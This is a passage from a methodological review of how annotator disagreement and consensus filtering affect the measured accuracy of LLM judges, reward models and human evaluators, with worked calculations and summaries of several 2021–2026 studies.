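Self-review isn't a perfect test of error either. Another item states that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, then claims that it can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction and later rejected their own explanation, but two of the other three annotators thought it made sense. People can also defend a bad answer because they remember giving it. If Weber-Genzel and colleagues had instead kept only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted, 642 labels would have remained, about 1.3 per item. That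 stricter test removes more mistakes but can also remove a sound minority view.

Chew and colleagues reanalysed the same data to see whether the disagreement came mainly from the items or from the annotators. When they measured error against the consensus label, items varied more than annotators, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on their model's scale. When they measured it against each annotator's own second verdict, annotators varied far more than items (1.19 and 0.05). They conclude that stable differences between people explain the disagreement better than difficult items alone.

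This conclusion is tentative because there were only four annotators. Someone who later rejects many of their own labels may have been careless the first time or strict the second time. Chew and colleagues also looked at who accepted whose explanations, and found that the items varied almost as much as the people judging them (0.97 against 1.08). Some pairs of annotators regularly accepted each other's reasoning, but Chew and colleagues point out that they may have learned the same shortcut.

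### What a clearer rulebook can repair

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) found that better instructions can remove a large part of a disagreement. They took yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies and wrote codebooks (the definitions and rules that annotators follow) based on the published descriptions. They then coded 100 texts for each task themselves, without discussing difficult cases. Their agreement ranged from an alpha of 0.87 for negative campaigning to slightly below zero for emotive rhetoric.

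For one of the less reliable tasks, which concerned an adversary's domestic politics, the same three people coded the same texts again with a new codebook. It had clearer definitions, explicit rules about what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Before the change, a pair of coders disagreed on 36% of the texts on average. If the overall mix of labels stayed about the same, the new codebook cut that disagreement by about half, to roughly 18%.

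A new team might gain less. These coders had already read every text once and had written the new rules themselves, so they may have reached a shared understanding that the written rules don't convey. But the rules probably account for some of the gain. Most of the recent language models also agreed more with the human coders under the new codebook, and the researchers report an improvement among crowdworkers randomly assigned to one version or the other. Two small models did worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were harder for them to follow.

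This is also a single task with plenty of room for improvement, and an alpha of 0.64 is still below Krippendorff's threshold of 0.8. Nakamura and colleagues expect some ambiguity to remain under any useful codebook. A mechanical rule, such as counting a keyword, would produce near-perfect agreement but might miss the concept the researcher wants to measure. Telling coders to answer "no" whenever a text is unclear could have the same effect. If the consultancy told its experts to reject every doubtful report, they would disagree less, but some of the rejected reports would be usable.

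Even specialists often disagreed about the difficult texts. For two of the 14 tasks, Nakamura and colleagues recruited five political scientists who worked on the subject. For each task, the specialists labelled the ten texts on which 13 language models had agreed most and the ten on which they had agreed least. The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on the texts with the most model agreement and 60% on those with the least. With two possible labels, 60% is not far above the 50% expected from random labelling. The researchers' own agreement also fell from 93% to 60%.

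Five specialists and 40 texts are a small sample, and the specialists were using the unrevised codebooks. They could not work out what an unclear rule meant from their expertise alone. With better rules they might have agreed more often, as the researchers did on the other task.

### What the votes can and cannot separate

A consensus filter uses only the votes, not the reasons annotators disagree. The votes still carry some information, because items on which five annotators agree unanimously tend to divide people less. In a pilot study, Nie and colleagues collected 50 new labels for each of 100 SNLI items on which all five original annotators had agreed. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same label and rises as the labels spread out. The average entropy was 0.31 for these items, compared with 0.80 for the SNLI items on which only three of five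 had agreed.

The filter is much worse at explaining a split. The consultancy's three experts agreed on 140 reports and split on 60, and at least two very different situations could have produced those numbers:

- All 200 reports are clear, and each expert gets about 11% of them wrong through inattention. The chance of a split is then 3 × 0.11 × 0.89, or roughly 30%, which gives 60 reports. The filter discards only clear reports on which somebody slipped.
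- About 148 reports are clear, and each expert gets 5% of those wrong. The other 52 are evenly balanced, so the experts split on three quarters of them, or 39. Slips split about 21 of the clear reports as well. The filter discards all 60 and keeps the other 13 balanced reports.

A larger panel of experts can separate most slips from close divisions of opinion. If ten experts are each wrong 11% of the time, at least eight would agree on a clear report about nine times in ten, but on a finely balanced report only about one time in nine.

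The experts might split five to five because the rule is vague, because they lack a document, because they hold different professional standards or because nobody yet knows the answer. In the first two cases, the consultancy could rewrite the rule or find the document, then keep the report with an agreed label. In the other two, the disagreement would probably remain. The filter doesn't distinguish between these causes and would discard the report in all four cases.

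Even a lone dissenting vote is often legitimate. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels in their dataset by how few of the four annotators had chosen them, and only 42 of the 100 most suspicious labels were errors. When they ranked the labels by the 100 votes per item in ChaosNLI instead, 35 of the top 100 were errors. The best of their human methods, which counted how often the other annotators had accepted the reasons for a label, found 47 errors in its top 100.

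## How much less accurate are evaluators on items that divide people?

Evaluators match human labels much less often on contested items than on clear ones. In the most direct recent measurement, language models matched a human coder on 81% to 89% of clear texts but about 65% of contested ones. The rate drops partly because evaluators make more mistakes on contested items and partly because the human labels are less settled.

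### Scoring models against a held-out coder

Nakamura and colleagues had 13 language models label the same texts as three human coders across 14 political science tasks. They set one coder aside and counted a text as clear if the other two gave it the same label, and as contested if they differed. They then scored each model against the coder they had set aside, repeated this for all three coders and averaged the results. The coder whose label served as the answer therefore did not affect whether the text counted as contested.

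In the seven tasks where the coders agreed more (alpha above 0.4), the models' average agreement with the held-out coder fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on contested ones. In the other seven tasks, it fell from about 0.81 to 0.65. A coin toss would match a yes-or-no label half the time, so the models' margin over chance shrank by more than half in both groups.

These figures understate the gap between unanimous and split texts, because the clear score includes some split texts marked by the dissenter's answer. Suppose two coders answer yes and the third answers no. When the third coder is set aside, the other two agree, so the text counts as clear, but the right answer is no and a model that sides with the majority gets no credit. When either of the other coders is set aside, the remaining two disagree, so the text counts as contested and the right answer is yes. The contested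 score therefore measures agreement with the majority on split texts.

The published agreement rates allow a rough correction. In the more reliable tasks, pairs of coders agreed on 87% of texts on average, so all three agreed on about 81 texts in every 100 and split on 19. The 81 unanimous texts give 243 comparisons, one for each coder. The 19 split texts add 19 comparisons with a dissenter, whom the models matched 34% of the time because they matched the majority 66% of the time. To average 89% over all 262 comparisons, they must have scored about 93% on the unanimous texts:

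(0.89 × 262 − 0.34 × 19) / 243 ≈ 0.93

In the less reliable tasks, where the coders split on about 37% of texts, the same calculation gives 90%. Both results are approximate because they pool texts from seven tasks. The estimated gap is about 27 points in the more reliable tasks and 25 in the others. A unanimity filter would have kept texts on which these models score at least 90% and discarded those on which they score about 65%.

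A trained team with better codebooks would probably have split on fewer texts. Nakamura and colleagues therefore repeated the test on three more studies, using other researchers' coding instructions. One of the three studies had 12 categories instead of two. Many of the recent models again matched the held-out coder much less often on contested texts, though the pattern was less consistent for weaker models.

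The models also disagreed more with one another on texts that split the coders. Nakamura and colleagues measured this with Gini impurity, which for two labels is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer yes. It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they divide evenly. In the more reliable tasks, it averaged 0.075 on texts where the coders were unanimous and 0.250 on texts where they split. In the less reliable tasks, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239. Two models picked at random would disagree on roughly one unanimous text in 13 and one split text in four. The choice of model therefore matters much more for contested items, and dropping them from a gold set would hide most of the difference between models.

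Disagreement between LLM judges can also help find contested items, but it picks up plain mistakes too. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many communities, two people and two LLM judges marked answers as correct or incorrect. The people disagreed on 27% of the answers the judges disagreed on, compared with about 3% of the answers the judges agreed on. In the other 73% of cases where the judges disagreed, the people agreed, so one judge contradicted both of them.

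### Human evaluators on the same kind of text

Careful human evaluators are also less accurate on contested items. On the 40 texts that political science specialists also labelled, the three coders matched a specialist's label 90% of the time for the texts on which the models had agreed most and 56% for those on which they had agreed least.

Crowdworkers matched the specialists 68% of the time on the texts where models agreed and 66% on the others. The gap was small because they were already doing poorly on texts that nearly every other group found easy. A small gap may therefore mean that an evaluator does badly on both kinds of item. The crowdworkers' agreement with the three coders fell more, from 66% to 51%.

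The models' average agreement with the specialists fell from 90% to 56%, but this is weak evidence about their accuracy because Nakamura and colleagues picked the texts by how much the models disagreed. If nine of 13 models answer yes on a text and four answer no, their average agreement with any specialist is either 69% or 31%, however good the best model is. Nakamura and colleagues didn't use the human coders' labels to pick the texts, so the drop in the coders' agreement is better evidence, though the sample is small.

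### Safety judges under strict and lenient rules

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested LLM judges that read a written safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then label the agent's behaviour safe or unsafe. Many of the records came from ASSEBench, a benchmark that gives each record two human labels, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient standard. Weng and colleagues called a record clear if its two labels matched and ambiguous if they differed. Only about 10% of the benchmark is ambiguous, so they drew 150 records of each kind to compare them.

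A record is ambiguous here if its verdict depends on how strict the standard is. Two annotators might still agree on such a record if both were told which standard to apply. These records therefore most resemble items that are contested because an instruction leaves the threshold open.

Weng and colleagues counted how often each judge's verdict changed when they changed the policy, but they don't report accuracy for the two groups. They changed the policy in three ways. They reworded it without changing its meaning, which three annotators had to confirm. They added irrelevant details such as a version number. They also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks. The four judges were small, inexpensive models like those developers often use for this work.

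| Judge | Reworded: clear | Reworded: ambiguous | Irrelevant details: clear | Irrelevant details: ambiguous | Strict to lenient: clear | Strict to lenient: ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.7% | 3.8% | 9.3% | 14.0% | 58.7% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.3% | 4.0% | 3.3% | 4.0% | 31.3% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.7% | 3.3% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.5% | 25.9% | 2.7% | 2.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% |

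The figures for rewording exclude verdict changes that also happen when a judge is given the identical policy again. Gemini's figures are high because they include unreadable replies as changed verdicts. Without those replies, its figure for clear records is about 6.5%.

Rewording changed verdicts on clear records almost as often as on ambiguous ones, so a test with only clear records would still have exposed this weakness. Irrelevant details had more effect on ambiguous records for three of the four judges, but the comparison used only 50 ambiguous records per judge, so DeepSeek's 8% represents four records.

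Nakamura and colleagues found a stronger link between wording and contested items. They ran seven models with 64 versions of the instructions for each task, and six of the models gave more varied labels on texts that human coders had disagreed about. In the more reliable tasks, the Gini impurity of GPT-OSS-20B's labels across versions was 0.041 on unanimous texts and 0.165 on contested ones. One likely reason for the different result is that many versions left out whole parts of the instructions, such as the definition or the classification rules. Without a definition, a model can still label obvious texts but has to guess on borderline ones.

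When the policy switched from strict to lenient, every judge changed a larger share of its verdicts on ambiguous records than on clear ones, with gaps of 3 to 20 percentage points. Weng and colleagues take this as a sign that the judges respond sensibly to the threshold. But a judge that matched the human labels would have a gap of 100 points, because people gave every clear record the same label under both policies and every ambiguous record a different one. GPT-5.4-mini changed 59% of its verdicts on clear records and 70% on ambiguous ones.

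Some of that may not be the judges' fault. Weng and colleagues wrote their own strict and lenient policies, and under the strict one the judge had to call a doubtful case unsafe, so some clear records may deserve different verdicts under the two policies. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a judge is reliable wherever people agree.

A judge's score on contested items can depend heavily on which of the two sets of human labels is used as the answer key. The strict and lenient labels are opposites on all 150 ambiguous records, so a judge whose verdicts match 70% of the strict labels matches 30% of the lenient ones. The tester has to decide which standard the judge should apply before its accuracy on those records can be interpreted.

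### Close comparisons and split preferences

Many LLM judges compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. For these judges, contested items include pairs of nearly equal quality and pairs whose answers suit different tastes.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, asked people and LLM judges to compare chatbot answers. They reported that GPT-4, then a leading model, agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. They measured agreement both with and without tied votes. Leaving out ties removes many of the closest comparisons, much as a consensus filter would. It also raises the agreement expected by chance from one third to one half, because only two verdicts remain. A score without ties is therefore weak evidence of how a judge would do with them.

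The same researchers had one model answer each question twice, to get pairs of answers similar in quality, and asked GPT-4 to compare each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts only 65% of the time, and most of the inconsistent ones favoured whichever answer came first. The researchers note that people sometimes could not tell the answers apart either. In their later experiments, they counted a comparison as a tie if the verdict changed with the order.

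LLM judges may also call too few ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), a GPT-4.1 judge compared pairs of answers that Chatbot Arena users had already voted on, and called only 4.25% of the single-turn comparisons ties. When the judge and the user both picked a winner, they picked the same one in 2,298 of 3,400 cases, or 68%. A second method, which scored answers by the pieces of information they contained, contradicted the user in fewer cases (817 instead of 1,102) but also agreed with the user on a winner in fewer cases (1,862 instead of 2,298). Much of the difference comes from how often each method calls a tie.

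Each of those comparisons has one user's vote, so the votes can't show which pairs would divide people. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used two datasets with several votes per pair. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Annotators preferred different answers in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference. The original release of HelpSteer2 had only about 10,000 samples because its builders had excluded those with high disagreement, which Zhang and colleagues put back.

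They then examined reward models, which score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Developers use these scores to train chatbots. Ideally, a reward model would give similar scores to two answers that divide people. One model trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings, which run from 1 to 5, scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on the better one. The gap was still 1.22 points when they disagreed, and 1.34 points when some strongly preferred one answer and others the other.

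Even pairs that most annotators called a tie had scores 0.86 points apart. In MultiPref, a larger reward model called Skywork gave its preferred answer an average 76% chance of being better on such pairs, compared with 84% on pairs with a clear winner. These figures measure how decisive the models are, not how accurate, but they suggest that a developer can't rely on a narrow score difference to identify pairs that would divide people.

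Zhang and colleagues report that LLM judges also consistently pick a winner even when people disagree. This can penalise a chatbot for a reasonable policy, such as asking what an unclear request means or refusing a request that some people consider unsafe. The researchers also trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. These models were better at telling pairs that divide people from pairs they agree on, so some of the overconfidence comes from how developers build the models and can be reduced.

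### Evaluator mistakes and unsettled labels

A lower score on contested items can come from a worse evaluator, worse labels or both. Suppose each item has one right answer out of two. The evaluator finds it with probability e, the gold label records it with probability g, and their mistakes are independent. They match when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = e × g + (1 − e) × (1 − g)

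A measured accuracy of 66%, like the models' score on contested texts in the more reliable political science tasks, fits very different evaluators:

| Share of gold labels that are right | Evaluator's real accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66% | 66% |
| 90% | 70% | 66% |
| 70% | 90% | 66% |
| 66% | 100% | 66% |

In the last row, a perfect evaluator scores 66% because a third of the labels are wrong. The evaluator and the annotators may also make the same mistakes, for instance by misreading the same misleading phrase. They would then agree more often than the formula predicts, and the score would overstate the evaluator's accuracy. If two answers are equally reasonable, neither e nor g has a clear meaning.

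Medical studies show that a judge's measured accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of reference. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found agreement rates between LLM judges and experts from 0.66 to 0.96 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.83. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. The judge's verdicts were the same in both comparisons, so the 32-point difference comes entirely from the reference. Agreeing with at least one expert is much easier because, when experts split on a yes-or-no question, either verdict matches one of them.

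Combining several people's labels can also make the reference more stable. When Nakamura and colleagues compared the models with the majority label instead of with individual coders, Krippendorff's alpha rose by 0.08 on average. They caution that the labels may not be more accurate, because a majority can overrule a sound minority reading.

Some evaluators also become less reliable on contested items. Nakamura and colleagues had seven models label every text ten times with some randomness. GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts the coders had disagreed on and 11% of the others. The figures were 31% and 13% for LLaMA 3.1-8B, and 6% and 1% for Qwen2.5-14B. If a text has one right label, a model that changes its answer must be wrong at least once, whatever the gold label is. However, the other four models showed little difference, and a judge run with less randomness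 would probably change its answers less often.

The labels on contested items also carry some information. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) collected labels for more than 10,000 tweets in three subject areas to study how disagreement affects offensive-language detectors. Tweets with low annotator agreement were still useful for training, which they could not have been if their labels were random. A detector that does badly on such tweets may therefore be making real errors, although some of its apparent errors will be defensible readings.

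Annotator agreement makes the reference labels more reliable, but an evaluator can still score poorly against them. When two people agreed on whether a chatbot had kept, softened, dropped or replaced its original claim, the judge in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* matched their label less than half the time. When the four categories were merged into two, kept or dropped, it matched 85% of the time. The judge usually distinguished kept claims from dropped ones, but its finer distinctions differed from those of the two people. Because the people agreed on these responses, disputed labels probably don't explain most of the mismatches.

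### The measured gaps

Few studies report an evaluator's accuracy separately for clear and contested items. All the figures below come from the political science tasks of Nakamura and colleagues, so they may not apply to medicine, mathematics or code. The estimates for unanimous and split texts use the correction above. The table leaves out the models' agreement with specialists because the models' disagreement determined which texts were in each group.

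| Evaluator | Reference | Clear items | Contested items | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 models, more reliable tasks | Held-out coder | 89% | 66% | 23 |
| 13 models, less reliable tasks | Held-out coder | 81% | 65% | 16 |
| 13 models, more reliable tasks | Majority label, unanimous against split texts (estimate) | 93% | 66% | 27 |
| 13 models, less reliable tasks | Majority label, unanimous against split texts (estimate) | 90% | 65% | 25 |
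| Three human coders, 40 texts | Specialists | 90% | 56% | 34 |
| Crowdworkers, 40 texts | Specialists | 68% | 66% | 2 |
| Crowdworkers, 40 texts | Three human coders | 66% | 51% | 15 |

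## How much can a filter inflate a reported accuracy?

Dropping contested items inflates reported accuracy by the share of items dropped, multiplied by how much worse the evaluator does on them than on the rest. In the more reliable political science tasks of Nakamura and colleagues, models did 23 points worse on contested texts. With that gap, dropping 30% of items would inflate reported accuracy by about 7 points.

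### From a gap to an overstatement

Call accuracy on the retained items K, accuracy on the discarded items D, and the discard rate d. Over the whole pool of annotated items, the evaluator's accuracy is

(1 − d) × K + d × D

A filtered test reports only K, which is higher than this by

d × (K − D)

In real use, the overstatement depends on c, the share of contested items in the evaluator's actual workload, rather than on the discard rate. It equals c × (K − D) if the evaluator is as accurate on contested items in use as it was on the discarded ones.

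The table uses K = 0.89 and D = 0.66, the models' average agreement with a held-out coder on clear and contested texts.

| Contested share | Accuracy | Overstatement if the test reports 89% | Wrong verdicts per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 0 points | 110 |
| 30% (d = 0.3) | 82.1% | 6.9 points | 179 |
| 60% (c = 0.6) | 75.2% | 13.8 points | 248 |

These figures are illustrative because they assume the filter kept only clear items and dropped only contested ones. Nakamura and colleagues' clear group also includes some texts on which one of the three coders dissented. The overstatements would be 8.1 and 16.2 points with the 93% estimate for unanimous texts.

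The contested share in use can easily be higher than the discard rate. The consultancy's three experts agreed on 140 of 200 reports and split on 60, so its discard rate is 30%. Suppose the consultancy later adds a simple software check that correctly handles 100 of the clear reports and sends only the rest to the AI reviewer. The reviewer now gets 40 clear reports and 60 contested ones, so c is 60%. Its accuracy on each kind of report hasn't changed, but its overall error rate is now more than twice the rate measured on the filtered test.

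The overstatement also differs between evaluators, so a filter can change which one looks better. Suppose reviewer X is right on 92% of clear reports and 55% of contested ones, while reviewer Y is right on 90% and 75%. X scores two points higher on a filtered test. But if 30% of all reports are contested, Y's overall accuracy is 85.5% and X's is 80.9%. Y is the better choice whenever more than about 9% of reports are contested.

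### When nobody scored the discarded items

The formula needs D, which many published tests don't report. Even without it, one can calculate the highest and lowest possible accuracy on the whole pool. Suppose the AI reviewer is right on 126 of the 140 retained reports, or 90%, and nobody checks its verdicts on the other 60. Its accuracy on all 200 would be 63% (126/200) if it got all 60 wrong and 93% (186/200) if it got them all right.

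The width of this range always equals the discard rate, here 30 points, however large the test is. A larger test reduces only the sampling error. For the 90% accuracy, that error is about 5 points either way with 140 retained reports and would fall to about 1.6 points with 1,400.

Assumptions can narrow the range. If the reviewer does no better on discarded reports than on retained ones, which fits most of the measured gaps, the top of the range falls to 90%. If it also does at least as well as a coin toss on them, the bottom rises to 78%. The second assumption is less safe, because a reviewer that accepts nearly every borderline report would do worse than a coin toss if most of them should be rejected under the right standard.

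Nakamura and colleagues propose a method called ambiguity-aware bounds, which usually gives a tighter range. It treats an item as unknown only if people who have studied it conclude that more than one label is defensible. If one annotator just made a mistake, the item keeps its correct label. They developed the method for estimates such as the share of texts that contain a threat, and they find the two ends of the range by counting every ambiguous text first as a "no" and then as a "yes". Testers can do the same for accuracy by counting each ambiguous item first as a miss and then as a match.

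Suppose the consultancy's experts revisit the 60 disputed reports and settle 20 of them, where they had disagreed only because somebody had misread a table or lacked a document. The reviewer was right on 14 of those 20. The other 40 disputed reports each have two defensible verdicts. The reviewer's accuracy is then at least (126 + 14)/200, or 70%, and at most (126 + 14 + 40)/200, or 90%. The range has shrunk from 30 points to 20. It would widen again if the experts also found ambiguous reports among the 140 they had agreed on.

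People can estimate how much of a large collection is ambiguous without reading every item. Nakamura and colleagues have several language models label the whole collection and flag the items on which the models disagree, as a sign of ambiguity. People then review a random sample to measure how far the flagged share is off. For example, if 15% of the collection is flagged, and the flagged share of the sample is 3 percentage points higher than the share people judge ambiguous, the corrected estimate is 12%.

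Nakamura and colleagues tried this on 4,525 passages from United Nations speeches, to see which countries present climate change as a security issue. In a random sample of 200, they judged 24 passages ambiguous. That was enough ambiguity for different defensible labels to reverse the direction of an estimated relationship. Methods that assumed one right label per passage gave much more precise estimates, but Nakamura and colleagues consider that precision misleading.

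The bounds depend on people recognising ambiguous items. Marking a clear item as ambiguous only makes the range wider than necessary, but missing an ambiguous one may make it too narrow. Nakamura and colleagues therefore recommend marking an item as ambiguous whenever a defensible alternative can't be ruled out. Testers also need access to the discarded items. ProcessBench dropped about 30% of its solutions and doesn't include them in the benchmark, so outside users can calculate only the wide range.

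### Contested items that get past a small panel

A real filter also lets some contested items through. Suppose 70% of all suitable experts would choose label A for an item and 30% would choose B. Three experts picked at random all choose A with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%, and all choose B with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%. So they are unanimous 37% of the time, and 7.3% of those unanimous labels (2.7/37) are B, which most experts would reject.

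| Experts who would choose A | Three experts are unanimous | Unanimous labels that are B | A fourth expert agrees with the unanimous label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 37% | 7.3% | 67% |
| 90% | 73% | 0.1% | 90% |

Five experts would be unanimous on a 70–30 item only 17% of the time, and 1.4% of their unanimous labels would be B.

Because of leakage, the discard rate is a poor estimate of how many items were contested. Suppose that 120 of 200 reports are clear and never split the experts, and that the other 80 divide experts 70–30. A filter that requires three experts to agree will pass about 30 of those 80. The consultancy would then discard 50 reports, or 25%, although 40% were contested. One in five of the retained reports would still be contested.

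A filter that misses some contested reports inflates accuracy less than one that removes them all. If an evaluator is right on 89% of the clear reports and 66% of the contested ones, it scores 84.4% on the 150 retained reports and 79.8% on all 200, so the filtered score is 4.6 points too high. Removing all 80 contested reports would make it 9.2 points too high.

*FindTheFlaws* rechecked the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond, which provides a rough test of whether one panel's agreement carries over to new experts. According to Vals AI, a company that tests language models, Diamond consists of questions that expert validators answered correctly and at most one of three non-experts did. That selection guarantees the validators a high score, so estimating how well specialists in general would do requires new experts.

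In 2024 OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, as a comparison for its new model o1. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 outscored them, with 77.3% correct. A press report reposted by the website Human Progress puts the experts' score at just under 70%. That is not much higher than the 65% that GPQA's builders report for experts on their questions generally, in a passage quoted on Belshaw's blog.

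If all GPQA questions had been equally hard for experts, choosing the ones the validators got right would only have selected for luck, and new experts would have scored 65% again. If each question had been one that either every expert or no expert could answer, new experts would have got nearly all the Diamond questions right. The score reported for OpenAI's recruits is much closer to the first case, but they may have known less about the exact topics than the validators, or tried less hard.

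Many of the new experts' wrong answers were probably mistakes, not signs that the official answer is disputed. *GPQA* attributes many of the original experts' errors to the difficulty of the questions, and puts expert agreement at 74% after a cautious allowance for this. In *FindTheFlaws*, new experts who saw a worked solution to each Diamond question disputed only 3.5% of the answers. GPQA Diamond is therefore good evidence that other experts will score lower than the panel on questions chosen because the panel got them right, but weak evidence that many contested questions passed the filter.

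Filtering also affects claims that a model has matched human experts. The human score should come from people whose answers weren't used to choose the questions. Otherwise the filter raises the human score directly, while the model's score rises only if the same questions are easy for the model.

### When models do the filtering

Some builders use language models instead of people to decide which items to keep. This is much cheaper, but mistakes that the models share pass the filter as agreed labels. Suppose two models each get 10% of yes-or-no items wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 81% of items and both wrong on 1%, so about 1.2% of the retained labels are wrong. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they never disagree, the filter removes nothing, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Another model that makes those same mistakes would score 100%, although its real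 accuracy is 90%.

*MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) is a test for methods that detect false claims in language models' answers. Dentan and colleagues began with 6,448 answers to factual questions in four languages and had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 label every claim as correct or incorrect. They first included a neutral label for ambiguous or irrelevant claims, but it caused most of the disagreements between annotators, so they removed it and instead dropped every answer in which the two models disagreed about any claim.

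The filter removed material that people disagree on. Two human annotators had a kappa of 0.797 on 100 random answers drawn before filtering and 0.922 on 200 random answers from the retained set. The two samples contained different answers, so chance may explain part of the rise. Dentan and colleagues wanted to keep ambiguous claims from distorting the evaluation of new methods. A method's score on MUCH is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle those claims.

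The filter also removed long answers more often than short ones. It retained 75.6% of the answers but only 60.8% of the claims. Discarded answers averaged 8.5 claims, twice the 4.26 in retained answers. A single disagreement was enough to remove a whole answer, even if most of its claims were clear, so longer answers had more chances to fail. If two models have a 95% chance of agreeing on each claim, independently of the other claims, they will agree on every claim in 81% of four-claim answers and 66% of eight-claim answers.

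Some of the models' shared mistakes probably remain. On the retained answers, the two people agreed less with the models' labels (kappas of 0.821 and 0.848) than with each other (0.922). One likely reason is that both models labelled claims using the same three short extracts from one Wikipedia page, while the people could consult any page. Dentan and colleagues found that the remaining disagreements often arose when the original page lacked the necessary information, and two models that lack the same fact can agree on the same wrong label.

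An evaluator's score is harder to interpret when its own verdicts help set the gold labels. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested 60 versions of an LLM judge, combining ten models with different prompts and reasoning settings. For each of 600 difficult exam questions, every version was given an AI system's answer and the official answer, and judged whether the system was right. If at least 90% of the versions agreed on a verdict, it became the gold label. This settled 553 items, and the researchers labelled the other 47 by hand.

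The judges' average accuracy was 96.5%, but this method could not have produced an average below about 90%. All 60 judge versions agreed on 429 items, so they all scored 100% on those. On another 124 items, at least 90% of the versions matched the label by definition. Even if every version had been wrong on the remaining 47, the average would have been (429 + 0.9 × 124)/600, or 90.1%. An individual judge could have scored below this minimum, but the actual scores ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%.

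The published figures also show roughly how accurate the judges were on the 47 items that people labelled. An average of 96.5% means about 579 correct verdicts out of 600. The unanimous items account for 429 of these, and the 124 near-unanimous items account for 112 to 122. That leaves 28 to 38 correct verdicts on those 47 items, or about 60% to 82%. If Vaugrante and Hagendorff had dropped them, the average would have risen to between 97.8% and 99.6%.

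They acknowledge that taking labels from the judges' own consensus weakens the accuracy results. The judges could see the official answer, so mistakes shared by nearly all of them may have been rare. In a task without an official answer, such as deciding whether a research report is acceptable, the same method could count a widespread bias as accuracy.

Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, used models both to create and to filter the items. They instructed an AI customer-service agent to behave well, adequately or badly on one criterion, such as friendliness, and paired two records of the agent doing the same task under different instructions. The gold label is the record made under the better instruction. Two LLM judges compared the records without access to the instructions, and Chang and colleagues dropped a pair if either judge chose the wrong record.

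To check the filter, Chang and colleagues had three people compare the records in each of 150 pairs and rate their own confidence. The majority's choice matched the gold label for 73.3% of all the pairs and for 84.6% of the 104 that passed the filter. Average confidence barely changed, from 1.49 to 1.51 on a scale from 0 to 2. They conclude that the LLM judges remove pairs that annotators disagree on rather than pairs they find hard. If so, a filter could improve the labels without making the test much easier.

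The evidence for this is thin. The filter dropped only 46 of the 150 pairs, and agreement among the people (Krippendorff's alpha) rose only from 0.350 to 0.383, so the retained pairs divided people almost as much as the full set did. The better match with the gold labels probably comes mostly from removing pairs in which the instructions hadn't produced the intended difference. The human majority agreed with the gold label on only 14 of the 36 pairs that the first LLM judge rejected. It agreed on eight of the ten pairs that the second judge rejected, so the second judge removed mostly good items.

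Retries can also hide how much a filter removes. When a pair failed, Chang and colleagues generated a new one for the same task and criterion, up to two more times. They generated 1,673 pairs in total and kept 1,000, so they rejected 40%. Comparing the 1,000 kept pairs with the 1,125 combinations of task and criterion would suggest a discard rate of only 11%.

A model that helps to filter a test doesn't always do well on it. Chang and colleagues kept only pairs on which both LLM judges agreed with the gold label. They then had these two models and 23 others score each record separately, and counted a model as right if it gave the better record a higher score. One filter judge was right on 80.5% of pairs and ranked seventh, but the other was right on only 62.4% and ranked 20th. It gave the two records equal scores in 29% of pairs, which counted as misses. The filter judges would probably have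 a larger advantage on a test that used the same kind of verdict as the filter.

### How common contested items are in practice

The overstatement in real use also depends on c, which varies greatly between tasks. In the 14 political science tasks, three coders split on 28% of texts on average, from 2% for negative campaigning to 70% for emotive rhetoric. These shares are calculated from the rates of agreement between pairs of coders that Nakamura and colleagues report. Two of the three pairs disagree on each split text, so the share of split texts is 1.5 times the average rate of disagreement between pairs. If c equalled these shares and each task had the average gap for its group, scoring only the clear texts would overstate accuracy by about half a point for negative campaigning and 11 points for emotive rhetoric.

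People who judge the work of AI agents can disagree even more often. Chang and colleagues' annotators split two to one on 49% of the 150 pairs of records. They were software engineers and computer science researchers, not customer-service managers, and they had to choose a winner even when the two records were almost equally good. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, annotators differed on at least one question in about half of the episodes.

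Annotators can disagree much less on specific questions, as in *DRBench Pro*, where they checked reports against one criterion at a time. A gold set for checking whether a report states a required figure will contain fewer contested items than one for judging whether the whole report is good enough to send to a client.

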